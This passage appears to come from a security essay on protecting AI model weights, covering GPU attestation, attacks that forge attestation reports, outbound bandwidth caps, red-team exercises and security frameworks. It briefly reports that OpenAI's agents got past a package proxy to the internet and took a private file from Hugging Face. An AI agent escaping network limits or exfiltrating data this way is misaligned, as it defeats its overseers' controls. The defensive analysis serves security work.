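*C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, puts the GPU's attestation evidence into one report for the whole machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. The setup also encrypts the links between the CPU and the GPUs.

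*C8s* also explains that a GPU in Nvidia's confidential mode needs a CPU with confidential computing. The CPU anchors the attestation, so a CPU failure can undermine the protection of a GPU that works correctly. Other accelerators may need a different arrangement. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs distinguish accelerators with built-in support from designs that connect an accelerator to a protected area on the CPU. A company with four chip families could get a different guarantee from each, so its key server has to identify which guarantee each attestation report provides.

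### When attestation fails

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks on confidential computing, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require physical access to a machine and can extract secrets from memory that the processor is supposed to protect. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that on Intel's systems these secrets can include the attestation key. An attacker with that key can forge attestation reports.

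An attacker can carry out a physical attack without entering the victim's data centre, although Banerjee and colleagues considered physical access infeasible for models in the cloud. The attacker can buy a server, attack it at home and use its key to convince a verifier that a workload is running safely. Ordinary attestation shows that a genuine processor signed a report, but not who manages the machine. If the key server accepts any genuine processor, it may send the model's decryption key to the attacker's machine.

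Sakurai doesn't expect robust hardware fixes soon, because the weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai proposes that the organization managing a server issue a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the normal report, then confirms that the same identifier appears in the organization's certificate. A forged report from the attacker's server fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to a processor the organization never certified.

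The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on two Intel systems. The design also supports AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator. This makes it useful in a mixed fleet, because AMD's and Intel's own methods of proving who manages a machine each work only on that company's processors. Sakurai's design does not address attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines, such as a dishonest technician.

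Attackers don't always need physical access either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack chain on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root secret behind the processor's attestation keys. If an intruder did this to a server the organization had registered, checking who manages the machine would not help, because the identifier would be correct. The organization could revoke the certificate, but only after discovering the theft.

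These attacks weaken attestation as evidence but do not make it useless. An intruder who has only root on a cloud host still has to defeat the processor's protection, which is much harder than reading ordinary memory. Besides requiring a valid attestation report, a key server should check who manages the machine and whether the company expected a workload to start there.

### Outbound limits

Stolen data has to leave the cluster, so a company can block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. This also makes it harder for an intruder's software to receive commands. Staff then have to request new connections, which may delay urgent work.

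Permitted outbound connections are the weak point. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package proxy and then used well-known websites that many companies allow. Keeping a local copy of approved packages on a server with no route to the internet would remove the proxy's connection, but updates would be slower.

A bandwidth limit addresses the theft of weights even if the intruder finds an exit. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that caps the total outgoing data from each Weight Enclave. If the weights occupy S bytes and the cap is B bytes per second, copying them takes at least

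T = S / B.

The table assumes one terabyte of weights and four bytes of text per token.

| Cap | Tokens per second that fit | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB per second | 25,000 | 116 days |
| 1 MB per second | 250,000 | 12 days |
| 40 MB per second | 10 million | 7 hours |

A low cap on outgoing data works for a model that a few researchers use internally, but a popular public service sends so much text that its cap would have to be high enough to hardly delay a thief. The SL5 draft acknowledges that the method assumes weights much larger than the necessary output, and it suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

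Distributed storage weakens the cap further. If four enclaves hold the same weights, an intruder in all of them can take a different quarter from each and finish in 29 days instead of 116. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to about a week. The company should therefore set one limit that covers all copies.

An attacker can exfiltrate small secrets quickly even at the lowest cap in the table. The 731 MB private file that the agents took from Hugging Face would take about two hours, and a signing key would take a fraction of a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some valuable research ideas fit into a brief conversation or on a single screen.

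The cap also conflicts with training across several sites. Under the SL5 draft, each Weight Enclave must stay in one building, and transfers above the limit must use encrypted physical media. The draft says distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. A developer that trains across three states, as Amazon's cluster for Anthropic might allow, would have to change its methods or accept a weaker limit.

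### Exercises across company boundaries

A control can pass its own team's test and still fail when combined with another company's settings. RAND advised AI developers in 2024 to hire outside red teams, but a red team learns little about the later controls if the first one stops it. The company can avoid this by giving the testers a starting position at each stage. It can place a dummy model filled with random numbers in its registry so that the exercise doesn't put the real weights at risk.

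| Starting position | Control to test | Result that would indicate success |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a serving container | Isolation | The testers cannot reach the host or a second test account |
| A copied health-reporting credential | Binding to a workload | The other cloud refuses it |
| A job in the evaluation cluster | Separation of stages | The registry refuses to release the dummy model |
| Write access to the registry | Signature check | The training cluster rejects an altered dummy |
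| The dummy weights in an enclave | Outbound limit | The transfer stays below the cap and triggers an alert |

The testers should then try the whole route without help, because controls that work separately may share a credential or an administrator. The exercise can also measure how long the companies take to combine their records and revoke access. A few people at each company need to know about the exercise in advance so that they can stop it safely. The staff who respond to alerts should not know, because otherwise the exercise will mostly measure how they perform when they expect an attack.

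All of this requires permission in the contracts. The contracts need to name the accounts and systems that testers may enter, and allow testers to carry a credential from one provider to another. They should protect testers from legal action, require each company to hand over relevant logs within a fixed time, and require testers to stop if they see another customer's data. They should also set a deadline for repairs, given the slow response to the vCluster findings.

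A provider may also rely on subcontractors that never signed the customer's contract. Thiergart and colleagues address this by requiring the main supplier to pass the security requirements it must meet down to its own suppliers, with checks as far as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. Their draft also requires regular attempts to get data out of the enclave, and tests on a sample of accelerators before the company accepts delivery. It does not specify an exercise that follows one attack through several providers.

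Small customers may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but they can still open two accounts with one provider and, if its rules allow, test whether one account can reach the other. Exercises at any scale provide limited reassurance. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

### What the security frameworks require

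RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the best-known security levels for AI. According to Irregular's summary of the same name, the report identifies 38 attack vectors and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It defines five security levels, from protection against opportunistic criminals to protection against the most capable states, with benchmark measures for each. The levels made it much easier for companies to discuss how much security they needed. But estimating each vector separately doesn't show when a weak attacker could use one vector to get what a harder one requires.

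RAND has since extended the approach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, identifies 44 attack vectors against research knowledge and proposes another five levels, each building on the one below. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) recommends layered controls for every phase of an AI system's life. Its table for model weights matches each control to a list of threats. For example, it pairs digital signatures with supply-chain attacks and poisoned models, but doesn't cover an attacker who controls the signer. The table is a useful checklist, but a company could complete it without finding any chains of vulnerabilities.

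The SL5 draft, the most demanding successor to the 2024 levels, comes from a non-profit task force that included staff from AI developers. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, because the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its rules on composition attacks come closest to analysing combined weaknesses, but they concern operations on accelerators. The draft has no general requirement to search for chains across a company's systems. Later versions could add one, since this version leaves out most ordinary security controls.

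*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes standards for preventing tampering with models, a goal that a focus on theft can obscure. The standards include separate protections against major intelligence agencies and against the most capable states. The registry example is a tampering attack, and a bandwidth limit would not stop it.

The clearest requirement to look for chains is control RA-5(10) in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *RA-5(10) Correlate Scanning Information*, requires organizations to combine scan results to find "multi-vulnerability and multi-hop attack vectors". Its guidance suggests attack trees, which are closely related to attack graphs. But the control is an enhancement to ordinary vulnerability scanning, so a company can scan every machine without adopting it. Scan results also leave out most of the permissions and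 assumptions that connect steps in different clouds.

Another control, IR-4(4), requires organizations to combine information about incidents. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it in the high baseline, the set of controls for systems where a failure would do the most harm. The control would have suited the scattered warnings at OpenAI. However, it covers a single organization and helps only once there are incidents to compare.

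NIST's AI-specific guidance is still unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the catalogue to five uses of AI, including development. (NIST renamed it in October 2026 after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.) The newest overlay text on the project's page is a January 2026 outline covering predictive AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, but it was a preliminary draft.

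| Framework | Main method | Analysis of combined weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 levels | Attack vectors and benchmark measures | Vectors estimated individually |
| RAND's 2026 guide | Controls matched to threats | Not in its table for model weights |
| SL5 draft | Strict controls with long preparation times | Only for operations on accelerators |
| NIST RA-5(10) | Combined scan results | Explicitly required where an organization adopts it |
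| NIST IR-4(4) | Combined incident information | Only after incidents, within one organization |
| NIST's AI overlays | Controls adapted to five uses | Not settled |

A company that wants to find chains can adopt RA-5(10) now and extend it beyond scanners to permissions, artifacts and suppliers. The company would still need the detailed controls in the other documents to break the chains it finds.

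### Cost and new attack surface

Security components can become steps in an attack, as the Trivy scanner and OpenAI's package proxy did. They often need wide permissions or connections to many systems, which makes them attractive targets.

Hardware controls have the same problem. Some proposals for proving who manages a machine rely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component. Sakurai objects that this exposes the system to attacks on TPMs, and cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for each TPM report. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the competing design Sakurai is promoting, because an attacker who steals the organization's certificate key can register their own machine.

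Using different products can improve security, but the NIST text in the SL5 draft warns that diversity also increases complexity and can lead to unauthorized configurations. The draft therefore requires it at a specific point. Each link between buildings must have two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so an attacker has to defeat both to read the traffic.

The strictest controls may be impractical for most companies. An AI service for the public can't disconnect from outside networks, and few developers would give up training across several sites. The SL5 draft is mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more inside the company than as a public service. A smaller company would probably gain more from removing unnecessary credentials and separating its signing system, neither of which requires special hardware.

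Whether a control is worth adding depends partly on the new paths it creates. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a signature check reduced the chance of tampering with the next model from 18% to about 1%. Suppose the check also introduces a new route to the same goal, with probability c and independent of the others. The total risk becomes

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − c).

This stays below 18% as long as c is less than about 17%, so the check would be worthwhile for this goal even if it were fairly easy to attack. A control that removes only two percentage points of risk would stop being worthwhile at a much lower value of c. Before installing either control, a defender should add its software, credentials and administrators to the attack graph and search for paths again.
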